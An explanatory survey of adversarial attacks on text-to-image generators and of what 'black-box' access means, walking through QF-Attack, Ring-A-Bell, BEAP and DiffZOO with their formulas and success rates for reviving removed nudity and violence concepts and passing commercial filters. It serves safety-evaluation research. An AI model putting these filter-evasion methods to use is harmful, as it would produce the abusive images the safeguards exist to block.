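# Transfer of attacks from public proxy models to closed image generators, and what counts as black-box access

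## Image generators, proxy models and the words for access

A text-to-image generator is a machine-learning system that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Some developers publish their generator's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with a powerful enough computer can run the model, inspect it or change it. Stable Diffusion is the best-known open model. Other developers keep the weights private and sell a service. The customer types a prompt into a web page, or sends it through a programming interface (an API), and receives a picture. The closed services are large; OpenAI says its users make 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026).

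Companies put safety filters around closed image generators to keep some pictures, such as gore or convincing fakes of real people, from reaching users. Evaluators testing these filters cannot inspect the system, so they often develop a difficult prompt on an open model and then try it on the closed one. The *target* is the image generator, including its filters, whose safety is in question. The *proxy* (also called a surrogate, substitute or shadow model) is the model the evaluator runs locally in the target's place. Researchers often call such work a "black-box" test, but they mean different things by the phrase, and the differences are hard to follow without knowing what happens between the prompt and the picture.

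### From prompt to picture

The harmless prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" is the worked example in *What is prompt transformation?*, a Microsoft help page for DALL-E 3, one of OpenAI's earlier image models.

A filter checks the prompt first. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model since succeeded by version 2.6, describes two checks. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy before anything goes to the image system. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, then examines all the text and images that go into the image tool. The Seattle prompt passes both, though the user learns this only when a picture arrives. A user whose prompt fails gets a refusal, and companies differ in how much the refusal reveals. Google's documentation for its Gemini image models lists different kinds of return codes for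 prompts and images blocked by the filter. The model can also decline in plain text to draw the picture. A Google customer can therefore tell roughly at which stage a request failed.

Many services also rewrite the prompt. In Microsoft's example, the six-word prompt about Seattle grows to more than eighty words, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle, Puget Sound and Mount Rainier. A language model does the rewriting with some randomness, so the same prompt can be rewritten differently next time. DALL-E 3's content filter runs after this step, so it checks text the user did not write. The API returns this text with the image, so the user can read it. Google's Imagen models also rewrite prompts by default, but customers can switch this off, and the rewritten prompt is returned only if the original had fewer than 30 words.

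Newer systems do more at this stage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" that adds reasoning and live web search. Mediasat reports that Images 2.6 lets developers set how much the model plans a scene before drawing it. In these systems, the rewritten prompt is probably only part of what shapes the picture.

The next three stages are the generator proper. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a survey, set them out for Stable Diffusion. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that stand for its meaning; Stable Diffusion uses CLIP, a public encoder. A denoising network then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step. To keep the picture close to the prompt, the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt's vectors and once with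 an empty prompt, and exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(*z*, ∅) + α [ε(*z*, *c*) − ε(*z*, ∅)]

Here *z* is the unfinished picture in compressed form, *c* the prompt's vectors, ∅ the empty prompt, ε the network's estimate of the noise and α a number greater than 1. After the last step, an image decoder expands the compressed result into the pixels of a watercolour of Seattle. An outside user doesn't see the vectors, the noise or the compressed picture. OpenAI's API is a small exception, because it can send partial images while an edit is still in progress.

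The public may not even know whether a closed service has these three parts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as native to a general-purpose model and contrasts it with the DALL-E series. The card for Images 2.5 covers the training data and filters but does not describe an encoder, a denoising network or a decoder. The pipeline described here is Stable Diffusion with commercial filters around it, and it is a working assumption for any particular closed target.

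The image filter runs last. At OpenAI, the safety reasoning model checks the finished picture and withholds it from the user if it breaks the policy. Some services return a little more than a refusal. According to Google's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, Imagen customers can ask for codes that explain a block and for rounded safety scores on both the input and the output.

All of this fits into one function. Let *x* be the prompt and *s* the randomness of a single run (the rewriter's choices and the starting noise). Let *G*(*x*, *s*) be the picture that the generator draws before the final check, *A* the prompt filter and *B* the image filter. The target is then

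*T*(*x*, *s*) = *G*(*x*, *s*), if *A* passes the prompt and *B* passes *G*(*x*, *s*)

*T*(*x*, *s*) = ⊥, otherwise

where ⊥ stands for a refusal. The user picks *x*, usually has no control over *s*, and observes *T*(*x*, *s*). Anything the service returns besides, such as a rewritten prompt, a reason code or a safety score, is side information, *r*. The proxy is *P*(*x*, *s*), a generator with no filters or with filters that its owner has switched off, so that it never returns ⊥.

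### Attacks, and what a proxy is good for

In this literature, an attack is any deliberate search for an input that makes a model go wrong, even in a trivial way. One method in the survey by Zhang and colleagues adds five characters to a prompt so that the picture no longer matches it. For example, the user asks for Seattle and gets something else. If *E* is the text encoder, *x* the original prompt and *x*′ the altered one, the search looks for the *x*′ that minimises cos(*E*(*x*′), *E*(*x*)), a measure of how closely the two encoded prompts point in the same direction. The attacker needs only the encoder for this and can search without generating any images. A second method in the survey runs an image classifier on the generator's output and adjusts the prompt to produce pictures that the classifier no longer recognises as the original subject. This takes far more computation because every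 trial runs the whole generator.

Both are white-box attacks on Stable Diffusion. White-box access means that the attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients from them. A gradient shows how much each small change to the input would raise or lower a chosen score, so the attacker can pick promising changes without guessing. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), also includes knowledge of the training data in its definition. Under every definition, black-box access goes through the target's ordinary interface, but there is disagreement about what else the attacker may know or have.

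In a transfer attack, the attacker uses the gradients of the proxy *P* to find a prompt *x*\* that scores well on *P*, then submits *x*\* to the target *T*. In the pure form, the attacker does not use the target at all before that last step. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of attacks on image classifiers, gives the example of someone who writes malware to get past a victim's scanner but cannot test it on the scanner first.

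A query attack uses the target from the start. The attacker submits *x*₁, uses the result *T*(*x*₁, *s*₁) to choose *x*₂, and continues until an input works or the budget runs out. If the target is a classifier that returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate a gradient by making small changes to the input and noting how the scores change. If the classifier returns only its final label, the attacker has to search along the boundary between labels. According to NIST, recent methods against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

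Hybrid attacks combine transfer from a proxy with queries to the target, and Suya and colleagues find two main types. In the first, the attacker uses the proxy to find a good starting point or to narrow the set of changes worth trying, then completes the attack by querying the target. In the second, the attacker uses the target's responses to improve the proxy, for instance by training it further on them, and then transfers attacks from the improved proxy. The second type can look like a plain transfer attack if a paper describes only its final step.

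Attackers have three reasons to use a proxy even when the target is available online. First, a proxy gives them gradients, which no closed service provides. Second, it lets them run more trials. Real targets have rate limits and charge for each picture, and an attacker may also want to avoid suspicion, as Suya and colleagues point out. A local model has none of these limits, and its owner can fix *s* and repeat a run exactly. Third, *P* always returns the picture, which matters more for image generators than it did for classifiers. When *T* returns ⊥, the attacker does not know whether the filter stopped a picture that was nearly what the attacker wanted or one that was nowhere near it. However, findings about *P* have to be tested on *T*, and whether they hold may depend heavily on which parts the two have in common.

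Stable Diffusion is the obvious proxy and also a very common target. Zhang and colleagues observe that most of the attacks and most of the defences in their survey use it, and they attribute this to its open code and wide deployment. Much of the published research on attacking image generators is therefore about a model whose weights anyone can download.

Studies score all these attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that meet the study's criterion of success. For *n* attempts it is

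(1/*n*) Σ *J*(*T*(*xᵢ*, *sᵢ*))

where *J* is the judge, human or automatic, and gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A great deal hangs on *J*. In the tests on its card for Images 2.5, OpenAI ran a fixed set of prompts, written to produce forbidden pictures, through the complete system. For the version named Sunburst, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, 21.9% to a block and 1.09% to a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. A study that counted every returned picture as a filter evaded would get about 78% from these figures. A study that required a forbidden picture would get about 1%.

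The success rate also depends on the choice of prompts. In OpenAI's results, the last figure ranges from zero for extremism to 2.86% for the category of violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. OpenAI graded the pictures automatically and warns that some labels may be wrong. Because *s* changes from run to run, the reported rate also depends on whether a study counts attempts or prompts. If a prompt works one time in ten, ten independent tries will succeed at least once about 65% of the time. Suya and colleagues complain that attack papers typically report the success rate, and the number of queries if the attack uses any, but ignore how success varies between examples and tasks.

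### Where the words came from

Researchers studied transfer in classifiers before image generators existed. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the wider study of attacks on machine learning to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by changing a few words. The field became popular a decade later, after others showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a deep network mislabel a photograph. An altered input that fools one classifier often fools another that the attacker never examined. According to Biggio and Roli, researchers showed this for older learning algorithms before they showed it for deep networks. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) experimented on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. They found that transfer depends on how sensitive the target is to small changes of input, how closely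 the two models' gradients line up, and how smooth the proxy's loss (the score the attacker optimises) is. Simple proxies often did better than complex ones, because a complex model's loss has many local dips and peaks, and an attacker can end up in one that no other model has.

Researchers have used "black-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently from early on. Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge by four items: the training data *D*, the features *X* that the classifier reads, the learning algorithm *f* and the trained parameters *w*. A hat over an item means that the attacker has only a stand-in for it. Someone who knows the features, gathers similar data and trains a substitute classifier of a different type has (*D̂*, *X*, *f̂*, *ŵ*), which Biggio and Roli call "gray-box". A year later, Demontis and colleagues, including Biggio and Roli, described the same knowledge but called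 the attack "black-box", adding that the attacker cannot query the target. A single NIST document uses both terms for transfer attacks. It lists transfer from a substitute among the black-box methods for fooling a trained classifier, but calls transfer the most popular gray-box method for corrupting training data, citing Demontis and colleagues.

When papers listed the four items next to the label, readers could ignore the label and look at the hats. Studies of image generators seldom give anything so exact, so readers have to rely more on the label, which was never a literal description. Biggio and Roli reserve "black-box" for an attacker who lacks even the features, but they concede that such an attacker still knows a good deal. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that it reads pixels, and can guess from its task what sort of pictures it was trained on. Suya and colleagues, who classify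 attacks along four axes of access, let a black-box attacker know more or less about the target's architecture and training, as long as the attacker can't access its parameters. NIST's black-box attacker may have query access but has no other information about how the model was trained.

Suppose an evaluator develops a prompt on Stable Diffusion and sends it once to a closed service, which returns a refusal and a reason code. The evaluator has never had the target's weights, but may know, or have good grounds to suspect, that the service uses the same public text encoder as the proxy. The reason code also shows which filter stopped the request. Whether this counts as a black-box test depends on whether the label describes contact with the target, knowledge of it, or feedback from it.

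## Black-box as no access to the target model itself

On the widest definition, the evaluator who tried a Stable Diffusion prompt on a closed service ran a black-box test, because the evaluator never had the service's weights or gradients. Software the evaluator ran locally beforehand does not affect the label. *Erased but Exploitable* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) states that "black-box describes the attacker's interaction with the victim diffusion model". Its attack, BEAP, uses a language model, several image classifiers and a public text encoder. The paper still calls the attack black-box because the attacker neither takes these tools from the target nor reaches them through it.

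The attacker submits prompts and sees the generated images. The attacker also knows which concept the developer tried to remove from the model, but has no access to the model's weights, its training data, the removal algorithm or any internal safety score.

### The case for the wide definition

This use of "black-box" predates image generators. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that MetaMind, Amazon and Google had trained and hosted for them. They sent the MetaMind classifier a small set of images and trained a local substitute on the labels it returned. They used the substitute's gradients to choose new images to label, and repeated the cycle. They then used the substitute to make altered images, and the MetaMind classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. The same strategy with simpler substitutes reached 96.19%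 at Amazon and 88.94% at Google. Papernot and colleagues had complete access to their substitutes, but called the attack black-box because they could not see inside the targets. Two surveys, *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), also classify attacks that use a local substitute as black-box.

There is also a practical reason to allow public proxy models in black-box tests. A company testing its filters has to plan for attackers it knows nothing about. It can keep its weights on its own servers and limit what its API returns, but it can't stop anyone from downloading CLIP. Real attackers will use whatever is public, so a test that denied the evaluator the same tools would make the service look safer than it is.

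The best argument for the wide definition is probably that evaluators can apply it reliably. They know whether they had the target's weights, but they often don't know whether a closed service shares an encoder with their proxy. If the label depended on shared parts, evaluators often could not say at the time whether a test was black-box, and the answer might change years later when the company published a technical report.

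The 2016 work is only a partial precedent, though. The attacker knew nothing about the target's architecture or training data, and used the target's outputs to build the substitute. Papernot and colleagues found that the type, number and size of the substitute's layers made relatively little difference. Someone who attacks an image generator with a downloaded encoder may have an exact copy of one of the target's parts, which is a stronger position than the 2016 attacker had.

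### An attack on the text encoder alone

The attack that adds five characters to a prompt, used earlier as an example of a white-box method, comes from *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion* (Zhuang, Zhang and Liu, 2023). Later papers call it QF-Attack. By the paper's definitions, the attack is neither white-box nor black-box. It is not white-box because the attacker has only the CLIP text encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 shares, and it is not black-box because a black-box attacker would have only the target's inputs and outputs. The paper accurately calls the attack "query-free", whereas an earlier attack cited in the paper needed 10,000 queries to find one prompt.

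The basic version of QF-Attack pushes the picture away from the prompt in any direction. A second version removes one chosen thing, and the technique behind it reappears in later work. Suppose the attacker wants to take the rain out of a picture of a street. The attacker writes *n* pairs of sentences that differ only in the rain, such as "a market square in the rain" and "a market square", and subtracts one encoding from the other:

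*dᵢ* = *E*(*xᵢ*⁺) − *E*(*xᵢ*⁻)

Here *xᵢ*⁺ is the sentence with rain and *xᵢ*⁻ the sentence without it. Each *dᵢ* is a list of positive and negative numbers, and the attacker keeps only the positions where the sign is consistent across the pairs. Zhuang and colleagues used ten pairs and set the threshold so high that all ten signs effectively had to agree. The attacker then searches for five characters that change the prompt's encoding as much as possible at those positions, ignoring the other positions.

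They tested the attack on 20 harmless prompts, with ten images each, and scored how well each image matched its prompt. For the basic version, the best search method lowered the average score from 0.277 to 0.203, while five random characters lowered it only to 0.271. For the version that removes one thing from the image, the average score for that thing fell from 0.229 to 0.186. The averages don't measure how often the attack succeeded, but they show that someone with access only to the encoder can change what the whole generator draws.

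### Ring-A-Bell with the target's weights

In *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023) sought the opposite effect, looking for prompts that bring a concept back after a developer has tried to remove it. They first worked out how to find such prompts with full access to the target model, which makes it easier to see what their offline method leaves out.

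Suppose a developer has retrained Stable Diffusion so that it no longer draws rain. Let ε be the noise estimate of the original network and ε′ that of the retrained one. The original network draws rain when it receives the vectors *c*. The attacker wants a substitute input, *c̃*, that makes the retrained network do what the original does with *c*. If the two networks agree about the noise at every step, they will turn the same starting noise into much the same picture. The attacker therefore minimises

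*L*(*c̃*) = Σₜ 𝔼 ‖ρ [ε(*zₜ*, *c*, *t*) − ε′(*zₜ*, *c̃*, *t*)]‖²

where *zₜ* is the unfinished picture at step *t*, as the original model would have it on the way to a rainy scene, 𝔼 is an average over such pictures, and ρ is a weight.

The formula comes from comparing the probabilities that the two models assign to whole paths from noise to picture. Hsu and colleagues minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Each step of a path depends only on the step before, so the divergence splits into one term per step. At each step both models draw from a normal distribution, and they treat its spread as fixed. Each term therefore depends only on the distance between the two means, which leads to the squared difference between the two noise estimates.

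The attacker needs the retrained model's weights to compute ε′, so this is a white-box attack. The attacker also needs an unprotected model with a similar architecture, because otherwise the two noise estimates would not be comparable, and may need many samples to estimate the average. P4D, an attack Chin and colleagues published the same year, uses nearly the same formula but samples one step instead of summing over all steps.

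### The offline version

Ring-A-Bell itself drops ε and ε′ and keeps only the text encoder *E*. The attacker starts with *N* pairs of sentences, as in QF-Attack, but averages the differences instead of counting signs:

*ĉ* = (1/*N*) Σ [*E*(*xᵢ*⁺) − *E*(*xᵢ*⁻)]

Whatever the two sentences in each pair share, such as the market square, largely cancels out. Averaging over many scenes removes most of what is specific to any one of them, leaving *ĉ* as a direction that represents rain. Hsu and colleagues had ChatGPT write their sentences.

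The attacker then takes an ordinary prompt *x*, such as "a tram on a steep hill", and adds rain to its encoding:

*v* = *E*(*x*) + η*ĉ*

The number η sets how much rain to add. But *v* is a list of numbers, and an image service accepts only words. The last step is a search for a text *x̂* whose encoding lies as close to *v* as possible:

minimise ‖*E*(*x̂*) − *v*‖² over all texts *x̂* of *K* tokens

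A token is a word or a piece of one. There are too many combinations of tokens to try them all, so Hsu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidate texts, recombines and alters them, and favors those that score well. They started with 200 random texts and ran 3,000 rounds. If the pool stayed at 200, they scored about 600,000 candidates without generating any pictures.

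The final text may not mention rain, and it usually doesn't read like a sentence. When Komaei Koma and colleagues later ran a gibberish detector on Ring-A-Bell's prompts, it flagged all of them. Hsu and colleagues think the method can still work because removal methods break the link between a concept and its obvious words but may leave other ways to prompt it. In one of their examples, a model retrained with a removal method left cars out when given ordinary prompts but drew them again when given Ring-A-Bell's. The same happened with Van Gogh's style in three retrained models. They show example pictures for these two concepts but give no success rates.

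### Results on models with a concept removed

For the main experiment of 2023, Hsu and colleagues took 95 prompts for nudity and 250 for violence from I2P, a public set of problematic prompts. They generated one image per prompt with plain Stable Diffusion and each of seven protected settings, then classified the results automatically. Erased Stable Diffusion, Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not retrain part of the model. Safe Latent Diffusion, tested at three strengths, and negative prompts steer generation away from the concept without changing the weights. The table gives the attack success rates with no filter on the finished image.

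| Model | Nudity, original prompts | Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | Violence, original prompts | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Stable Diffusion | 52.6% | 93.7% | 60.4% | 96.4% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 12.6% | 35.8% | 42.4% | 54.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 30.5% | 91.6% | 34.0% | 76.4% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 12.6% | 61.1% | 20.8% | 50.0% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 2.1% | 42.1% | 16.0% | 19.2% |
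| Negative prompts | 4.2% | 34.7% | 28.0% | 80.0% |
| Concept Ablation | 58.9% | 89.5% | 62.0% | 97.6% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 37.9% | 68.4% | 50.4% | 79.6% |

Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate in every row. With Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting, the number of successful nudity prompts rose from 2 to 40 out of 95. Hsu and colleagues say in their introduction that the success rate rises by more than 30% for most removal methods. If they mean percentage points, this holds for six of the seven protected settings on nudity but only three of the seven on violence.

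Plain Stable Diffusion, in the first row, has nothing removed, yet its rate for nudity also rose, from 52.6% to 93.7%. Ring-A-Bell's prompts evidently express the concept more strongly than the originals do, so part of the rise in the other rows doesn't come from a hidden weakness in the removal. On the same kind of prompt, Erased Stable Diffusion produced nudity little more than a third as often as the plain model did. Concept Ablation is a poor test because it had removed almost nothing to begin with, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge.

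They also report a "union" score, which gives the attacker three versions of each prompt and counts a success if any of them works. By this measure, the success rate for nudity on the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reaches 100%. They also tested adding an image filter after the generator. On plain Stable Diffusion, the filter cut Ring-A-Bell's success rate for nudity from 93.7% to 30.5%, but for violence only from 96.4% to 82.8%.

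QF-Attack, the baseline in these tests, did no better than the original prompts in many of the settings. It was designed to remove content from images, and Hsu and colleagues had to adapt it to add content, so the comparison gives little evidence of how well the original attack works.

### Four commercial services in 2023

In September 2023, Hsu and colleagues tested their prompts on Midjourney, DALL·E 2, Runway's Gen-2 and a hosted version of Stable Diffusion XL. The results reflect the filters in use that year, and DALL·E 2 is now several generations behind OpenAI's current image model.

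The prompts came from those already made for the removal models, and the paper gives no rule for the choice and no success rate. It reports the average number of tokens that had to be adapted in each prompt before the service drew the concept. The averages for nudity and violence, respectively, were 36.75 and 5.25 for Midjourney, 44.5 and 35.5 for DALL·E 2, 33.5 and 4.5 for Gen-2, and 1.33 and 0 for Stable Diffusion XL. The paper does not state how many prompts were averaged, but the averages are all whole numbers or end in halves, quarters or thirds, which suggests only a handful per service.

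Hsu and colleagues used optimised prompts of 16 tokens on the services, and for nudity three of the four services needed more than twice that many adaptations. Without changes, these three blocked nearly all the prompts. The optimised text may still have helped. In an example limited to one prompt on DALL·E 2, the original prompt with the extra changes alone failed five times out of five, while the Ring-A-Bell version with the same kinds of change succeeded every time.

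These tests count as black-box under the wide definition, since the evaluators used only the ordinary interface. But they had to see the service refuse a prompt to learn that it needed more changes, so this wasn't an offline attack followed by one submission. The prompts needed almost no changes for Stable Diffusion XL, which is also the closest relative of the models on which they had worked. A shared design or a weaker filter could explain this, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

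### Black-box and white-box attacks compared

White-box attacks are not always stronger than black-box ones. Hsu and colleagues compared the black-box attack Ring-A-Bell with P4D, which uses the target's weights, in five protected settings. Ring-A-Bell did better in all five in one comparison and in three in another.

Komaei Koma and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with 200 I2P prompts for nudity and five removal methods, all applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its filters off. They judged success with a classifier not used in the search. Averaged over the five methods, the original prompts succeeded 27% of the time, Ring-A-Bell 42% and a white-box attack called UnlearnDiffAtk 56%. Ring-A-Bell raised the success rate from 26% to 61% on Receler, which adds a small erasing component to the denoising network, but lowered it from 12% to 2% on MACE. When they also required the picture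 to match the original prompt and look good, Ring-A-Bell scored zero on all five methods.

BEAP, their own attack, averaged 97.8%. It starts from the same averaged difference *ĉ*, but uses it only to pick 20 ordinary words close to the concept. A language model writes ten readable prompts, the target generates pictures from them, and automatic judges score the pictures for the concept, match with the original prompt, and quality. The language model then uses the scores to write ten more prompts. The search stops when a picture passes all three thresholds or after 100 pictures. BEAP used about 32 pictures per prompt, counting each failed search as 100.

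A test with a harmless object gave a similar result. Komaei Koma and colleagues wrote 50 prompts that asked for a golf ball and ran them on a model from which Receler had removed the concept of golf balls. The prompts on their own produced no golf balls. Ring-A-Bell produced them in 8% of cases and BEAP in 92%.

BEAP therefore has less access than UnlearnDiffAtk and a far higher success rate. Much of its advantage over Ring-A-Bell probably comes from feedback, since BEAP can check the target's output and try again up to 100 times, while Ring-A-Bell finishes its work before the target generates anything. The wide definition still classes both attacks as black-box. BEAP also depends on a target that returns every picture. Its test excludes services that withhold pictures, including a closed service whenever its filter blocks the result.

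### The exception for the text encoder

Hsu and colleagues write in their abstract that an evaluator can prepare the whole attack "without prior knowledge of the target model". When they describe the method, they add "except for the access of the text encoder". This could mean that the attacker needs some general text encoder, which would be an ordinary tool, or the target's own encoder, in which case the claim in the abstract is too strong.

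Komaei Koma and colleagues read it the second way. They write that Ring-A-Bell requires the text encoder of the model under attack, and they ran it with the one from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They still use it as their black-box baseline, but when they define their own attacker, they list the target's text encoder among the things a black-box attacker doesn't have. They therefore apply the wide definition in two ways, even though their paper has the clearest statement of it.

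Critics of the wide usage, including Dang, Hu and colleagues (2024) in *DiffZOO*, object that the CLIP encoder is a component of the generator, so an attacker who has it has part of the target. The usual reply is that anyone can download CLIP. This shows that the attack requires no leak or insider, but public availability is a poor test of whether an attack is black-box. Anyone can also download all of Stable Diffusion, so by the same reasoning an attack that computed gradients through the entire model would be black-box.

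Komaei Koma and colleagues avoid this by noting that their attacker obtains the encoder separately and never extracts it from the target. But two copies of the same weights give the same encodings and gradients, wherever the attacker found them. A stronger defence is that MACE and Receler change the denoising network, and an attacker who has only the encoder learns nothing about those changes. If the evaluation tests whether the removal worked, the attacker has no access to the part being tested. This defence fails if the developer builds the protection into the encoder and the attacker has a copy of that version.

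The dispute hardly matters for BEAP. Its default encoder is the CLIP model that Stable Diffusion 1.4 also uses, but Komaei Koma and colleagues also tried replacing or removing it. Over the four removal methods in that test, the average success rate was 97.5% with the shared encoder, 98% with the encoder of a later Stable Diffusion version and about 94% with no encoder. Ring-A-Bell cannot run without an encoder, so which one the attacker has matters much more. Hsu and colleagues varied the length of the prompt, the strength of the concept, the number of sentence pairs and the search method, but not the encoder. They note that the protected models use different versions of CLIP's encoder, which suggests an exact match may not be necessary, but they give no success rates by version.

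## Black-box as no knowledge of any part of the target

Dang and colleagues don't allow the exception for the text encoder. Their black-box attacker can send prompts to the target and see the images it returns, but can't use any component of the target, even a public one. By this standard, Ring-A-Bell and QF-Attack are not strictly black-box against Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the attacker runs the same CLIP encoder as the target. If the target has a different encoder, Dang and colleagues call the same procedure a transfer attack.

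Under this standard, whether a CLIP-based attack counts as black-box depends on what is inside the target, which an evaluator of a closed service often can't find out. The standard is easier to apply to Stable Diffusion, whose parts are public. An evaluator who worked only from prompts and images has met the standard.

An attacker under this strict definition may still run other models locally. DiffZOO, the attack that Dang and colleagues built to meet their own definition, uses the public language model BERT to suggest words and uses image classifiers to score the pictures. None of these is part of Stable Diffusion. It is harder to be sure that the attacker's models are separate from a closed service, because the company may not disclose what its filters are made of. The classifier that scores the attacker's pictures could also be the service's filter.

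Other researchers haven't settled on this usage. *Unified Prompt Attack Against Text-to-Image Generation Models* (2025) comes close, with a black-box attacker who sees the outputs "without insight into the architecture or parameters". *CAHS-Attack* (2025) searches CLIP's embedding space (the space of encoded prompts) for ways to make Stable Diffusion fail, and calls this black-box. But it classes JPA (Ma, Li and colleagues, *Jailbreaking Prompt Attack*, 2025), another CLIP-based attack, as white-box, apparently because JPA computes gradients. Dang and colleagues group JPA with Ring-A-Bell, among attacks that others call black-box.

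### Estimating a gradient from pictures

Without the target's weights or a copy of its encoder, the attacker has no gradient to follow. DiffZOO estimates one by zeroth-order optimisation, a family of methods that use only the values of a function. For a single variable *z*, the attacker raises *z* by a small step δ and scores the result, lowers it by the same step and scores that, then divides the difference by the distance between the two points:

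slope ≈ [*L*(*z* + δ) − *L*(*z* − δ)] / 2δ

Here *L* is the loss, which is low when the classifier sees what the attacker wants in the picture.

An attacker can't change a word in small steps, so DiffZOO works with probabilities. It uses BERT to generate 20 substitutes for each token in the prompt. Each token has a probability *z* of being replaced and 20 further numbers that set the chance of each substitute. To score a setting of these numbers, DiffZOO uses them to draw a random prompt, sends it to the target and runs the classifier on the picture.

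Suppose an evaluator wants rain in pictures of "a tram on a steep hill", and the only change on offer is to replace "steep" with "wet". A classifier scores each picture for rain from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1 minus that score. Pictures made with "steep" have an average loss of 0.8 and pictures made with "wet" an average of 0.4, though the evaluator doesn't know this. The probability *z* of using "wet" starts at 0.50, and the step is 0.10. Over many pictures, the average loss at *z* = 0.60 is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.56. At *z* = 0.40 it is 0.64. The estimate is

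slope ≈ (0.56 − 0.64) / 0.20 = −0.4

The loss falls as *z* rises, so the evaluator raises *z*. With DiffZOO's learning rate of 0.05, the basic update gives 0.50 − 0.05 × (−0.4) = 0.52. "Wet" is now slightly more likely, and the evaluator repeats the procedure from there. (DiffZOO uses a refinement called Adam, which rescales each slope by its recent size, so its actual steps would differ.)

In practice, each query gives one picture from one prompt, which contains either "steep" or "wet". Even if every picture scored exactly the average for its word, a single pair of queries would give a slope of −2, 0 or 2, and the sign would be wrong 16% of the time. The attacker therefore has to average many pairs. With DiffZOO's settings, one slope takes 12 pairs repeated 16 times, or 384 pictures.

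The step size is a more serious problem. Dang and colleagues give δ as a random number on the order of 0.00001. With a step of 0.00001 in the tram example and a separate random draw on each side, every pair would give a slope of 0 or about ±20,000. The average of 192 pairs would typically miss the true slope of −0.4 by roughly 1,000. Using the same random draw on both sides would remove that noise, but then the two prompts would differ in only one pair in 50,000. As printed, the method should provide almost no information about which way to move. The code may do something that the paper leaves out, and Dang and colleagues did test a version without the gradient, which gives some check on whether the gradient helps.

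Having more variables also increases the number of pictures needed. A 20-token prompt has 420 variables, 20 for whether to replace each token and 400 for which substitute to use. Testing each variable separately would take 161,280 pictures per update, and DiffZOO allows five updates. At one picture a second, all five would take more than nine days for a single prompt.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), which covers systems that read text from images, describes a method that needs fewer queries. Testing *d* variables one at a time takes 2*d* queries per step, but changing all of them at once in *q* random directions takes 2*q*, however many variables there are. DiffZOO's equations treat the variables one at a time, but its running times suggest that it changed many together. Dang and colleagues report the running time in hours but not the number of queries.

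The method also needs two pictures to compare. If a filter blocks both, the results look the same and the estimated slope is zero. *PLA* (2025) describes this problem for this kind of attack.

### Results on Stable Diffusion

Dang and colleagues tested DiffZOO on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four of the protection methods from Hsu and colleagues' experiment. They used 100 I2P prompts for nudity and 100 for violence. They detected nudity in the images with the classifier NudeNet and violence with another classifier, Q16. They set Q16's threshold at 0.95 because they found that the 0.5 used in earlier work gave too many false positives.

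They also ran a simpler version, DiffZOO-Lite, which swaps in random substitutes without estimating slopes. It tries as many finished prompts as DiffZOO does. The table shows attack success rates without an image filter, with the averages recalculated from the six results in each row. SLD stands for Safe Latent Diffusion.

| Attack | SLD, maximum | SLD, strong | SLD, medium | Erased Stable Diffusion | Concept Ablation | Forget-Me-Not | Average | Hours |
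|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity, original prompts | 8% | 27% | 41% | 9% | 6% | 37% | 21.3% | – |
| Nudity, Ring-A-Bell | 23% | 68% | 63% | 36% | 12% | 90% | 48.7% | 24.2 |
| Nudity, DiffZOO-Lite | 35% | 55% | 48% | 39% | 40% | 82% | 49.8% | 2.2 |
| Nudity, DiffZOO | 39% | 65% | 59% | 52% | 48% | 87% | 58.3% | 40.3 |
| Violence, original prompts | 16% | 2% | 1% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 5.7% | – |
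| Violence, Ring-A-Bell | 33% | 19% | 17% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 23.2% | 23.9 |
| Violence, DiffZOO-Lite | 72% | 95% | 90% | 62% | 70% | 92% | 80.2% | 2.3 |
| Violence, DiffZOO | 90% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 87% | 98% | 93.3% | 32.1 |

The preprint gives Ring-A-Bell's average for nudity as 42.67%, which is six points too low. The mistake probably came from leaving the 36% for Erased Stable Diffusion out of the sum but still dividing by six, which produces exactly that number.

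Dang and colleagues claim in their abstract that DiffZOO's average success rate is 8.5% above previous work, and they explain in the text that this is its lead over Ring-A-Bell on nudity. That lead is 9.7 points with the correct average and 15.7 with the printed one. DiffZOO's lead over DiffZOO-Lite is exactly 8.5 points, so they may have compared it with the wrong row. The 8.5 figure slightly understates their result.

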